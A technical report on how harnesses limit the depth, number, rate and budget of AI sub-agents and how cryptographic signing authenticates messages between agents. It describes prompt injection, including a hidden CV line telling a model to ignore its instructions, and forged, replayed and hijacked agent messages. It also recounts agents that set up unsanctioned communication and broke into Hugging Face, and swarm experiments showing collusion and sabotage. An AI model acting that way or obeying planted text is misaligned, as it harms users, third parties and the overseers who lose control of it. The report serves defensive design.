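# Limiting how fast AI agents create sub-agents, and authenticating the messages between them

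## Agents that create agents, and messages that can be forged

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as web search or a command line, so that it can act as well as write. Many agents can also create, or spawn, other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent spawns to do part of its work. The starting agent, its sub-agents, their sub-agents and so on form an agent tree.

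Two kinds of safeguard apply to such trees, and neither works well alone. Limits on spawning cap how deep a tree can grow, how many agents it can hold and how fast new ones can appear. Certificates, signatures and signed delegation let the receiver of a message check who sent it and whether the sender was authorized to make the request. A cap of five children per agent is easy to evade if any program can send a spawn request under another agent's name, and a valid signature doesn't stop a correctly identified agent from creating a thousand children.

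Groups of agents have already reached 1,000 members. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at the AI company Anthropic in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The experimenters, not the agents, set the size of the team. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a small virtual machine without internet access, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. A single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. The experimenters had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk or processor capacity.

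Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that, in comparisons across several companies, a single agent with packaged instructions for each speciality frequently beat a design with sub-agents, often at lower cost and with less delay. It still recommends sub-agents for work that can be done in parallel, and for cases where the text that one agent accumulates measurably degrades its performance. A tight limit on spawning may therefore do little harm in much ordinary business use, though it would rule out projects on the scale of the Fermat proof.

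### How one agent creates another

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt, which contains instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer. The model only produces text, and the harness carries out any actions the text requests, such as changing a file or sending a message. This makes the harness the natural place to limit the creation of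 sub-agents and to check messages.

An agent creates a sub-agent by calling a tool. In Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the parent calls a tool named Agent and supplies a task message. The harness then opens a new conversation with the model for the sub-agent, normally without the parent's conversation. The parent passes on only the task message, so that message must include any file names or earlier decisions the child needs. The child runs its own loop, possibly with fewer tools, and returns only its final message to the parent. The child can also create sub-agents, so "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents", according to the documentation.

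The model's output determines when and how often an agent creates sub-agents. A developer can tell the model in the prompt not to delegate needlessly, but Anthropic warns that this only steers the model, whereas the harness enforces numerical limits regardless of what the model produces. The sample configuration in the documentation prevents sub-agents from creating their own sub-agents, allows five sub-agents at a time, and stops the job when estimated spending reaches $5.

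*Quine* (Ke, 2026) builds the same sequence from parts that operating systems have had for decades. Each agent is a process, which is how an operating system runs a program. A parent creates a child process with a fixed mission. The child works in its own context, then returns a result and a number that indicates success or failure. An ordinary program of about 3,100 lines holds all the records and controls the process, while the model runs on a remote server and retains nothing between calls. An administrator can stop or restrict such an agent with the same commands used for any other program.

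Agents also work together best when their contact is limited to a prompt and a response. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle when they have to deal with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

### Why reading a message does not show who wrote it

Quine keeps an agent's mission and its input material in separate channels, but the separation weakens once the text reaches the model. Software converts the whole prompt into a single sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. That sequence includes the user's request, a web page, a sub-agent's report and the model's own earlier output. Labels mark the role of each passage. Bolin lists four roles for Codex's opening prompt, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and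 assistant. Developers train models to give each role its proper weight, so the separation depends heavily on how well that training works.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise each passage's label from a model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to real conversations with the labels switched. In four open models, text that sounded like a user's request still registered mostly as user text when it was labelled as tool output. Simply stating that the following text came from the user also made it register more as user text. Agents obeyed planted commands more often when the commands registered more strongly as the user's.

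Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The term dates from 2022 and refers to text placed in what a model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model complies. He contrasts this with attacks on databases, where programmers can pass a query and its data separately so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no such separation, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

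Training has made models less vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that the model will read. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on tests of this attack and the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported by Bao Yilong (2026) in Wallstreetcn. But an agent tree that reads hundreds of web pages gives an attacker many tries. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, and if attempts are independent, 24 tries against the stronger model give the attacker about an even chance of at least one success.

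Messages between agents add to the risk because agents forward them, summarise them and store them in shared memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) attributes this risk to systems that trust such messages by default, so that one local failure can spread to the whole system. Communication between agents also "typically lacks cryptographic message authentication", according to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and agents often identify the sender from role descriptions and the flow of the conversation, both of which an attacker can imitate.

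Some harnesses escape forged formatting in messages between agents. Before a parent agent reads a sub-agent's report, Anthropic's software inserts a backslash into any line that imitates the start of a new conversation turn and any tag that only the harness should produce. It never removes or rewords the report's text. This defeats forged labels, but a sentence that sounds like the user still reaches the parent unchanged.

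### Keys, signatures and three separate questions

If the model cannot tell who sent a message by reading it, ordinary software has to verify the sender using cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. A shared-key code, usually of the type known as HMAC, combines a hash with a secret key that sender and receiver both hold. The receiver recomputes the code and checks that it matches the one sent. Because either of them could have produced the code, it cannot prove to an outsider which one did. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using a pair of keys, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of the private key can produce for a message and that anyone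 with the public key can check. The receiver also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named party, and the receiver can rely on it only as far as they trust whoever signed it.

These tools bear on three easily confused questions: who sent a message (authentication), whether anyone altered it on the way (integrity), and whether the sender is allowed to make the request (authorization). A valid signature establishes both authentication and integrity, because the check fails if either the key or the text is wrong. Authorization needs a separate rule about who may request what.

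*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a $100 expense claim to illustrate the difference between delivering a signed approval and having the right to sign one. If the rule requires signatures from two of three named approvers, a thief who has two of their private keys can get the money, whether or not the expense was real. In the paper's experiments, two models, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, requested a protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of the trials in which the accompanying proof of approval was invalid. The tool's own check blocked all of these requests because it is a fixed calculation that rejects every invalid proof. The models' request rates are more informative, since they show how little protection there would have been if the decision had rested with the model.

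*MIRROR* (2026) proposes a way to detect altered messages without signatures. It accepts that signatures would solve the problem, but notes that someone must issue, store and replace a private key for every agent, inside software that is prone to leaking what it holds. Using signatures also requires deciding exactly what an agent's identity refers to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has granted it. A thousand copies of one research agent share a model and a configuration, so a certificate that identifies only the model or the configuration would not distinguish one copy from another.

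### A market report for five dollars

The rest of this report uses one example. A user asks an orchestrator to write a market report and gives it a budget of $5. The user is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. The orchestrator spawns a research agent and gives it 50 cents. The research agent spawns a search agent with 10 cents, which looks something up, reports back and then terminates. Two task messages travel down the tree and two reports travel up. The orchestrator can open the user's internal sales files, which the market report will draw on, while the search agent needs only the web.

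Five things can go wrong: the tree of agents grows without limit, someone forges a message, someone replays a genuine message, a sub-agent receives too much authority, or an attacker takes over an honest agent.

Agents can keep creating sub-agents endlessly even without an attacker. The research agent may find the subject too broad and create ten search agents, and each of those may do the same if it has the same tool. The "10 cents" in a task message is only text until the harness starts tracking spending. Threat models built around an adversary tend to leave this failure out. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) names four dangers: a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting on their behalf (the "confused deputy"), stolen or replayed credentials, prompt injection that widens an agent's powers, and a compromised sub-agent. None of these covers a tree of agents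 that grows too large without any attack.

A forger might send the research agent a note in the orchestrator's style, saying that the budget is now $5 and that the findings should go to a new address. Someone who controls a relay between the two agents could also raise the budget by changing "cents" to "dollars" in a real message. An attacker can also register an agent under a misspelling or synonym of another agent's name, so that an orchestrator looking for one picks the other. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts this among the main threats.

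In a replay attack, an attacker resends a genuine message without changing it. For example, the research agent signs an order for a 10-cent search, and the attacker copies the order and delivers it another 49 times. Each copy has a valid signature. If the receiving software carries out all fifty orders, the searches cost $5, which is the user's whole budget and ten times what the research agent had to spend.

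Agents usually get excess authority because sharing credentials is convenient. If an orchestrator has a credential that opens the sales files, the simplest way to equip its sub-agents is to give them the same one, but then the search agent can read figures it doesn't need. According to an O'Reilly article whose author is developing his own protocol for the problem, when agent A delegates to B and B to C, each step usually either reuses the original credential, which grants too much, or carries none, which leaves no record of who authorised what. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run agents on shared API keys, the passwords programs use to access a service. Under their own rule, each delegation must narrow the set of permitted actions.

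An attacker who takes over an honest agent doesn't need to forge a message or steal a key. The search agent opens a web page with hidden instructions to name a certain firm as market leader and ask for a larger budget. The agent follows these instructions in its report, and its harness signs the report with the agent's genuine key. The research agent's harness checks the signature and finds it valid.

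## Limits on depth, number and rate of new agents

Suppose that every agent in a tree creates b children and that the tree stops d levels below the first agent. The first level then holds b agents, the second holds b², and the number of descendants is

b + b² + … + bᵈ = b(bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1)

for any b above 1. Three children and three levels make 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 descendants. Five children and five levels make 3,905, and 3,125 of those sit on the bottom level. A sixth level would bring the total to 19,530. If b is 1, the tree is a chain and has only d descendants.

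Every agent in such a tree can be behaving normally. Each one splits its work into five parts, which may be sensible for a broad subject, and cannot see the hundreds of others doing the same. In the market report example, if a research agent creates ten search agents and each of those creates ten more, there are 110 search agents. At 10 cents each, they cost $11, more than twice what the user allowed for the whole job.

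### What each limit bounds

A depth limit caps the length of any chain of parents and children. The harness gives each new agent a level number one higher than its parent's and creates no agents above the maximum level. Because d is the exponent in the formula, lowering it shrinks the tree quickly. With five children per agent, going from five levels to three cuts the number of descendants from 3,905 to 155. But a depth limit doesn't restrict how many children each agent can create. The 1,000-agent Fermat team that Martin and colleagues describe was only one level deep, so even a depth limit of one would have allowed it.

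A cap on children per agent bounds the branching factor b. If the cap covers every child an agent ever creates, then together with a depth limit it sets the maximum size of the tree. If it covers only active children, the parent can replace each one that finishes, so the cap doesn't limit how many are created over a day. Without a depth limit, even a cap of one child per agent allows an endless chain in which each agent creates the next.

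A cap on the number of agents running at once usually applies to the whole tree. It protects the machine and limits how fast a job uses computing power. For example, 20 running agents can use at most 20 agent-hours in an hour. It does not limit how long the job runs. The designer also has to decide what happens when every slot is full. If new requests wait, parents can fill all the slots while waiting for children that can never start, and the job freezes. Returning an error instead avoids this, because the parent can then do the work itself.

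A cap on the total number of agents created in a session is the only one of these limits that stops growth regardless of the tree's shape or how fast it grows. But a long, legitimate job can hit the cap before it finishes, and the harness can't distinguish that job from a runaway. Agents also vary a lot in cost, so counting them is a crude substitute for a spending budget. Every count also depends on the harness recognising which agents belong to the tree, and it can't do that if agents can obtain new identities.

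### Limits on rate

A rate limit caps how many agents can appear in a given time. It can't stop a tree from growing, but it can slow growth enough for a person or a monitoring program to step in. The usual method is a token bucket. Its "tokens" are only counters, with no connection to the text tokens that a model reads, so "permits" is a clearer word for them here. The method works as follows:

1. The bucket starts with B permits, which is also the most it can hold.
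2. New permits arrive at a steady rate r. Any that arrive when the bucket is full are lost.
3. Each spawn uses up one permit.
4. If the bucket is empty, the harness refuses the spawn or delays it until the next permit arrives.

The tree can create at most B + rt agents in any period of length t, because it starts the period with at most B permits and receives at most rt more. With a capacity B of 10 and a rate r of one permit a minute, an orchestrator can start ten agents immediately but no more than 70 in the first hour. B allows a useful burst at the start of a task, and r sets the long-run pace. The harness needs to store only the current number of permits and the time of the last update.

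The whole tree of agents has to share one rate limit, because separate limits for each agent slow the tree's growth but leave it exponential. If each agent can spawn one agent a minute, every new agent adds to the total allowance, so the tree can double each minute and grow from one agent to 1,024 in ten minutes.

A cap on the number of running agents also limits how fast new ones can start. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, is that the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If at most 20 agents can run at once and each lasts two minutes, the sustained rate can't exceed 20 ÷ 2 = 10 new agents a minute, or 600 an hour. The same cap allows 60 an hour if each agent takes 20 minutes, and 3,600 an hour if each takes 20 seconds.

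A cap on how many agents run at once allows a higher spawn rate when each agent finishes sooner. With 20 slots, a faster model will raise the spawn rate even if no one changes the settings. A shorter timeout has the same effect, because it frees slots sooner. For the market report, 20 slots running two-minute searches at 10 cents each would use up the $5 budget in about five minutes.

The total running time is 20 agent-hours per hour in all these cases, but the number of agents still matters because each new one has to read its instructions and any shared material from the start. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) identify this re-reading as the main recurring overhead of their system, which can start thousands of sub-agents. They suggest caching the shared text to reduce it.

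### The limits in current software

Anthropic lowered and then raised the default nesting depth for sub-agents in Claude Code, its programming agent, within half a year. In June 2026, it first let sub-agents spawn their own and capped chains at five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees" (Anthropic, 2026). By 22 July the default was no nesting, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026). The same version added a cap of 20 sub-agents running at once. In Anthropic's November documentation, *Create custom subagents*, the default depth is three, the cap of 20 remains, and the total number of sub-agents per session is unlimited.

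The cap of 20 also has exceptions. It doesn't apply in a mode named ultracode. Resuming a finished sub-agent takes up a slot without a check, so the running count can pass 20. A user can start a copy of the current conversation as a sub-agent, and the software will never refuse it. Agents that belong to scripted workflows or agent teams follow separate limits. These exceptions make sense for someone who has deliberately asked for a large job, but they mean that a Claude Code user can have more than 20 agents running.

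Codex has tighter defaults. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a maximum of six open agent threads and a depth of one, so a sub-agent can't create another. OpenAI advises against raising the depth without a specific need, because broad instructions to delegate can then turn into "repeated fan-out". It adds that the cap on threads doesn't remove this risk. By Little's law, six slots can still serve any number of agents in turn. For example, an experimental Codex feature starts one worker per row of a table, so a table with 10,000 rows leads to 10,000 workers, a few at a time.

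OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has much looser limits. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of five and a default of five active children per agent. Each nested orchestrator gets its own allowance, separate from the first agent's, so these two defaults permit 3,905 descendants at once. A third setting allows eight running children per spawning session, but it has no effect while the limit on children is five. A user may raise the number of children to 20, which permits 3,368,420 descendants at five levels. Memory or money would run out long before then, but it is better to set a limit than to rely on a crash to stop the spawning.

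GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically when something happens in a code repository, limits b instead. According to the May 2026 version of GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, a workflow can by default assign only one agent and one bot, and start only one other workflow. GitHub's reasoning follows the arithmetic above. If one workflow could spawn three agents and each of those could spawn three more, growth would be exponential. A cap of one keeps growth linear, but other measures have to end the chain. Issues and comments that a workflow posts don't trigger further workflows, each agent stops after 20 minutes by default, and only one agent job at a time can run on each AI engine.

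GitHub also enforces a delay of 10 seconds between agent assignments and 5 seconds between workflow starts, which users can't switch off. The default cap allows only one assignment, so the delays matter only when a developer has raised it. Five assignments then take about 40 seconds. A separate, optional setting limits how often a person can trigger a workflow, for example to five times an hour. By default it exempts everyone with permission to write to the repository, so it protects more against outsiders than against mistakes by trusted developers.

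| Software | Date of defaults | Levels of sub-agents | Cap on number | Most sub-agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026 | 3 | 20 running per session | 20, apart from the exceptions |
| Codex | June 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads | 6 |
| OpenClaw | undated | 5 | 5 active children per agent | 3,905 |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | May 2026 | no set number | 1 agent assigned per run | 1 per AI engine |

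The market report needs two levels of sub-agents, one for the research agent and one for the search agent. Codex's default would not allow the second level, so the research agent would have to do its own searching. Claude Code's default would allow both levels and one more. In OpenClaw, the search agent could have up to three more levels of sub-agents below it.

### How the harness enforces a limit

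A version of Claude Code from 19 July 2026 instructed the model not to create agents unless the user asked, and not to treat words like "thorough" as a reason to split up the work, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026). Anthropic introduced the cap of 20, which the harness enforces, that same week.

The harness can enforce a limit in two ways. It can leave the spawning tool out of the list it sends to the model, as Anthropic does for most sub-agents at the depth limit. A sub-agent without the tool does the work itself. Or the harness can keep the tool on the list and return an error when the model calls it. Claude Code does this when 20 sub-agents are already running, and the error includes an instruction not to try again. Without that instruction, a model might use up its remaining budget repeating a request that can't succeed.

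OpenClaw also removes the spawning tools from agents at the maximum depth. It checks the current setting, not the one in force when the agent started, so lowering the limit can take the tools away from agents that are already running. A limit imposed late doesn't stop existing agents, but an administrator can cancel an orchestrator and all its descendants together.

GitHub's agents have read-only permission, so an agent can only request that another agent be given work. A different part of the system checks the request, counts it and carries it out.

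These limits fail if an agent can start others without the counter registering them. Lumer and Paul's system shows how easily this can happen. Model providers cap the number of tool calls in a single reply, which also caps how many sub-agents a model can request at once. In Lumer and Paul's design, the parent agent writes a short program that starts the sub-agents, then runs it from the command line. Running the program takes one tool call, however many agents it creates. They present this as an advantage because the workload then determines the number of agents, and they keep a depth limit, three by default. But a safety limit that counted only tool calls would have counted a thousand agents as one call.

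The counter therefore belongs at a point that every agent has to pass. An agent can't do anything without calls to a model, so the connection to the model is a good place for it. In the Fermat run, each sandbox could reach the outside only through a gateway, which made all the calls to the model. Software in that position could count every agent, including any that a script had started, though Martin and colleagues don't describe the gateway as a spawn limiter.

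### Requiring an agent to keep some of the work

Numerical limits apply whether or not a delegation is useful. A depth limit of three, for example, blocks every sub-agent at the fourth level. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) instead proposes a rule about the content of the delegation. The rule was designed for Volt, a programming agent, to prevent a chain in which each agent hands its entire task to a sub-agent in the same words and no agent does any work.

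Under their rule, a sub-agent must fill in two fields before it can create another, one describing the work it is handing over and one describing the work it will still do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the harness rejects the request and instructs it to do the work directly. For example, a research agent couldn't pass on "find out how large the market is" unchanged, but it could delegate the search for sales figures and keep the job of comparing them.

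The rule has three exemptions. The first agent in the tree has no parent, so it can delegate everything. Read-only exploration agents are exempt because they can't spawn sub-agents. The rule also doesn't apply when an agent splits its work into independent parallel tasks because, according to Ehrlich and Blackman, siblings don't create a nested chain.

The rule gives a weaker guarantee than they claim. They argue that delegation must end even without a depth limit, because each level has strictly less to do than the one above. A recursion has to end if every step reduces a quantity that can't fall forever, such as the number of files left to read, but "responsibility" has no such unit. An agent could keep the task of tidying up the final wording and pass on everything else, and its child could do the same. The harness would be relying on a description that the model wrote, and numerical limits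 avoid that dependence.

The exemption for parallel work leaves a larger gap, because the exponential growth described at the start of this section comes from parallel splitting. Ehrlich and Blackman report no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they tested on a benchmark of questions about long documents, with no attacker trying to provoke it. The rule seems a good way to prevent empty delegation, but it would make sense to use it in addition to limits on depth and on the total number of agents.

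### How many agents are too many

Tom Davenport, a writer on business and technology, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He reasons that agents need a person in the loop to behave well and accurately, and that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He gives no measurement to support that figure. Codex's default of six threads would fall within it, but Claude Code's 20 would exceed it.

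His main evidence is a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In the best known, about 1,200 agents in a test found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In another incident, about 10,000 agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics, and OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that they had used a human researcher's private data.

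The Hugging Face case supports Davenport's worry about monitoring better than it supports his remedy, a law against large teams of agents. As he notes, the 1,200 agents were supposed to work individually. They became a group when they found a way to communicate. To cover such cases, the law would need to count agents that could communicate, whether or not anyone had meant them to. Effective isolation would have kept the agents separate, but limits on spawning would not have helped if the testers had started the agents themselves, as in most tests.

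Anthropic found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in its experiments on swarms of Claude agents. It warned that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to harmful results in a large group. This concern differs from Davenport's because a person could follow every agent in a group and still miss a problem that exists only in the group as a whole.

Large teams of agents also have benefits. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first computer-checked proof of the theorem, which took dozens of agents 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. The team of 1,000 agents produced another proof about nine times as fast. It used a third as many output text tokens (roughly 2 billion, compared with 6 billion), and its proof was a seventh as long.

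The number of agents doesn't account for all of that. The second team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt and a list of 60 statements to prove, which amounts to a good part of the plan. Martin and colleagues call it a toy experiment, and they don't report a run with the same model and head start but fewer agents. The earlier project also shows that adding agents doesn't help by itself. Its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work, and they recovered only after moving to a platform that recorded which pieces were still open.

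Few studies have directly measured what extra agents add, and Lumer and Paul's is among the cleaner ones. On 199 questions about documents of up to 4 million text tokens, a single Codex-style agent running GPT-5 had scored 71.75%. Their system, with the same model and a sub-agent for each entry or group of entries, scored 81.36%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4.2 to 14.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. These questions suit sub-agents unusually well because they require the same small judgement about thousands of separate entries. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same system added another 8.4 points, nearly as much as the sub-agents had, though both models are now well behind the best.

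Lumer and Paul didn't measure how much computing their system used, and the value of more agents may depend on that. A Stanford study found that single agents match teams when both use the same amount of computing, according to a headline in the newsletter Agentworld (2026). If that holds widely, much of the benefit of a team comes from using more computing, and its only advantage over a single agent given the same amount would be speed. *Coordination has a ceiling, and adding agents does not raise it* (2026), from the marketing newsletter Martech Futurist, reports research in which a group's accuracy peaked at a certain size and then fell. Both newsletters give brief second-hand accounts, which are not a good basis for choosing a limit on the number of agents.

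*AgentSpawn* (Costa, 2026) tested a system limited to three levels and four agents at once. The system used 54% more text tokens per task than a single agent and completed 67% of tasks, compared with 45% for the single agent. That is a relative gain of 49%, but another table in the paper shows gains of 74% to 97% on each of the three benchmarks. The overall gain can't be smaller than the gain on every benchmark, so these figures deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

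This evidence doesn't support a single limit on the number of agents. Large teams are useful when the work divides into many independent parts, and for a market report the useful number is probably a handful. But Davenport's objection is about oversight, and a team can be very productive while nobody understands what it is doing. Martin and colleagues used automated monitoring instead of having people watch 1,000 agents. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed all the actions afterwards. Davenport doubts that AI can do this monitoring. He points out that researchers at Google DeepMind, who also hope that agents will monitor each other, admit that they don't yet know how.

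The Fermat project also had the advantage that a computer can check a proof line by line, so the result is trustworthy even if nobody followed how the agents reached it. Most work lacks this advantage. If fifty search agents contribute to a market report, for example, somebody has to decide which of their findings to believe, and that gets harder with every agent added.

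## Budgets that parents divide among their children

Instead of counting agents, a harness can make every agent pay for its children. The first agent starts with a balance, and each agent covers its own work and its children's balances out of what it received. If agent v received B_v, spends s_v itself and gives each child u a balance B_u, the harness enforces

s_v + ΣB_u ≤ B_v

If this conservation rule holds at every agent, the whole tree can't spend more than the first agent's balance. The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. An agent without children spends at most its own balance. If each child's branch spends at most that child's balance, then the parent's branch spends at most s_v + ΣB_u, which is no more than B_v by the rule. The same step applies at each level up to the first agent, whatever the depth or shape of the tree.

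In the market report example, the research agent has 50 cents, so it can pay for at most five search agents at 10 cents each. The harness refuses to create a sixth, which prevents the tree of 110 search agents that would have cost $11. A search agent that creates ten helpers has to divide its 10 cents among them. If the harness also sets a minimum price of one cent per agent, the $5 budget caps the number of agents at 500, however they are arranged.

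The harness has to keep the balance in its own records, where agents can't copy it. If two children hold copies of the same 10-cent permission, each can spend the full 10 cents. A spending ceiling written into a delegation token has this weakness unless a ledger tracks what is spent under it.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves the rule for six quantities at once, including text tokens, seconds and retries. Its software checks a planned tree before the first call to a model. In the paper's worked example, an orchestrator gives its whole budget of 30 iterations and 100 calls to its three children, so a single step of its own would exceed the budget. The rule therefore needs to count what the parent itself uses. The proof assumes that each tool call uses a fixed, known amount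 of the budget. If the amounts vary, it limits only the expected use.

### Checking and paying in one step

Suppose the research agent has 10 cents left and starts two 10-cent searches at the same moment:

1. The first search reads the balance and finds enough money.
2. The second search reads the same balance before the first has paid.
3. Both searches run and pay, and the research agent has spent 20 cents out of 10.

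Each search followed the rule. To prevent the overdraft, the harness has to check the balance and deduct the price in one atomic step, so no other request can read the balance in between.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this fault with three child agents that shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each child checked the balance, called a model and then recorded the cost of 23 units. In all 30 trials, all three passed the check before any had recorded its spending, and together they spent 69 units. When a lock protected the check and the cost was reserved before the call, none of 30 trials exceeded the budget. The model settings made the trials nearly identical, so they show how the fault occurs but don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

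The locked version also did less work. It reserved a cautious estimate of 31 units per child, so only one child could start, although the budget would have covered the actual cost of two. Splitting the 60 units equally in advance gave each child 20 units, less than the estimate for a single call, so none could start. With 100 units to split, all three ran.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

Khan's main contribution is a catalogue of agents that spent more than their users intended. The cases come from 21 open-source projects on GitHub, mostly with at least 1,000 stars, that either offered a budget setting or had a public complaint about runaway cost. Khan searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, 28 are gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget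 features and 5 are borderline cases.

One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code's routine for compressing long conversations. Maintainers often fixed such faults within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented the overrun before a user paid for it.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
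|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Missing or misleading information about cost | 22 |
| Growth of the text sent to the model | 13 |
| Growth of stored data | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Only a tenth of the entries come from delegation. A cap on spawning would not stop a single agent that retries a failed call all night, but a spending budget would, so a budget is worth having even in software that never creates sub-agents.

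The catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having them. The causes it lists are also less certain than the cases themselves. A second person labelled the entries independently and agreed closely on whether each was a bug, a feature request or a maintainer's admission (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84). Agreement on the cause was only moderate (0.44), and Khan contradicts this figure by writing elsewhere that nobody repeated the sorting by cause.

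### A budget that a program cannot copy

Khan's proposed remedy is to make each budget an "affine" value in the programming language Rust, which means the compiler lets a program use it at most once. Spending from a budget uses it up and returns a new one holding the remainder. Splitting a parent's budget uses it up and returns two smaller ones. A program that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after giving it away doesn't compile. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty three-child program, and the compiler rejected all of them.

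The type prevents bookkeeping mistakes by programmers, but ordinary arithmetic enforces the cap. Before each call, the program estimates the highest possible cost, reserves that amount and refuses the call if the balance is too small. A four-line Python counter did equally well with a single agent, and a properly locked counter did equally well with three agents. With the type, programmers don't have to remember to add the lock.

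Reserving budget before the call matters more than the choice of programming language. In a test with a two-cent cap, Khan compared the Rust program with five existing set-ups, which either limited the number of steps or added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, and the Rust program never did.

There are several limits to this protection:

- The default estimate reserves 6.2 times the actual cost on average, which ties up money that other agents could use.
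- Some models produce hidden reasoning that the provider bills for, and the usual limit on output doesn't cover it. Khan recommends the provider's own limits as the main control for these models, which makes the method less useful for the many current models that reason before answering.
- The program trusts the provider's usage reports. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget without the program noticing.
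- The type works only inside a single running program, and none of the 21 projects was written in Rust.

### Contracts that set an agent's limits

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) makes the resource budget one part of a contract for a job. The paper cites a press account of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The contract also specifies the input, the required output, the permitted tools and skills, the time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping. It is unsigned, and a monitoring program enforces it and ends it as fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled.

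An orchestrator can issue contracts to its workers as long as their budgets add up to no more than its own. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. When a worker finishes under budget, the remainder returns to a shared pool.

In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. With contracts, average use fell 90%, from 34,606 text tokens per problem to 3,461. The variance was 525 times lower, which suggests that contracts eliminated a small number of runs that used very many tokens. The budget itself probably explains little of this, because at 50,000 text tokens it was far above what the agents under contract typically used. It is more likely that use fell because these agents had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and because their prompts included the remaining budget.

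The agents under contract solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for those without contracts. Ye and Tan note that this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss. Even if the loss is real, solving five fewer problems may be acceptable to avoid a runaway bill.

Another experiment tested the conservation rule by having an orchestrator divide 100,000 text tokens among a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, on 50 topics. Ye and Tan found that the workers' allocations never added up to more than the total. In one run, however, an agent that was allocated 40,000 text tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor receives a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not stop the one in progress. Khan's method of reserving the highest possible cost in advance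 prevents such overruns when the estimate is sound, but it leaves money idle.

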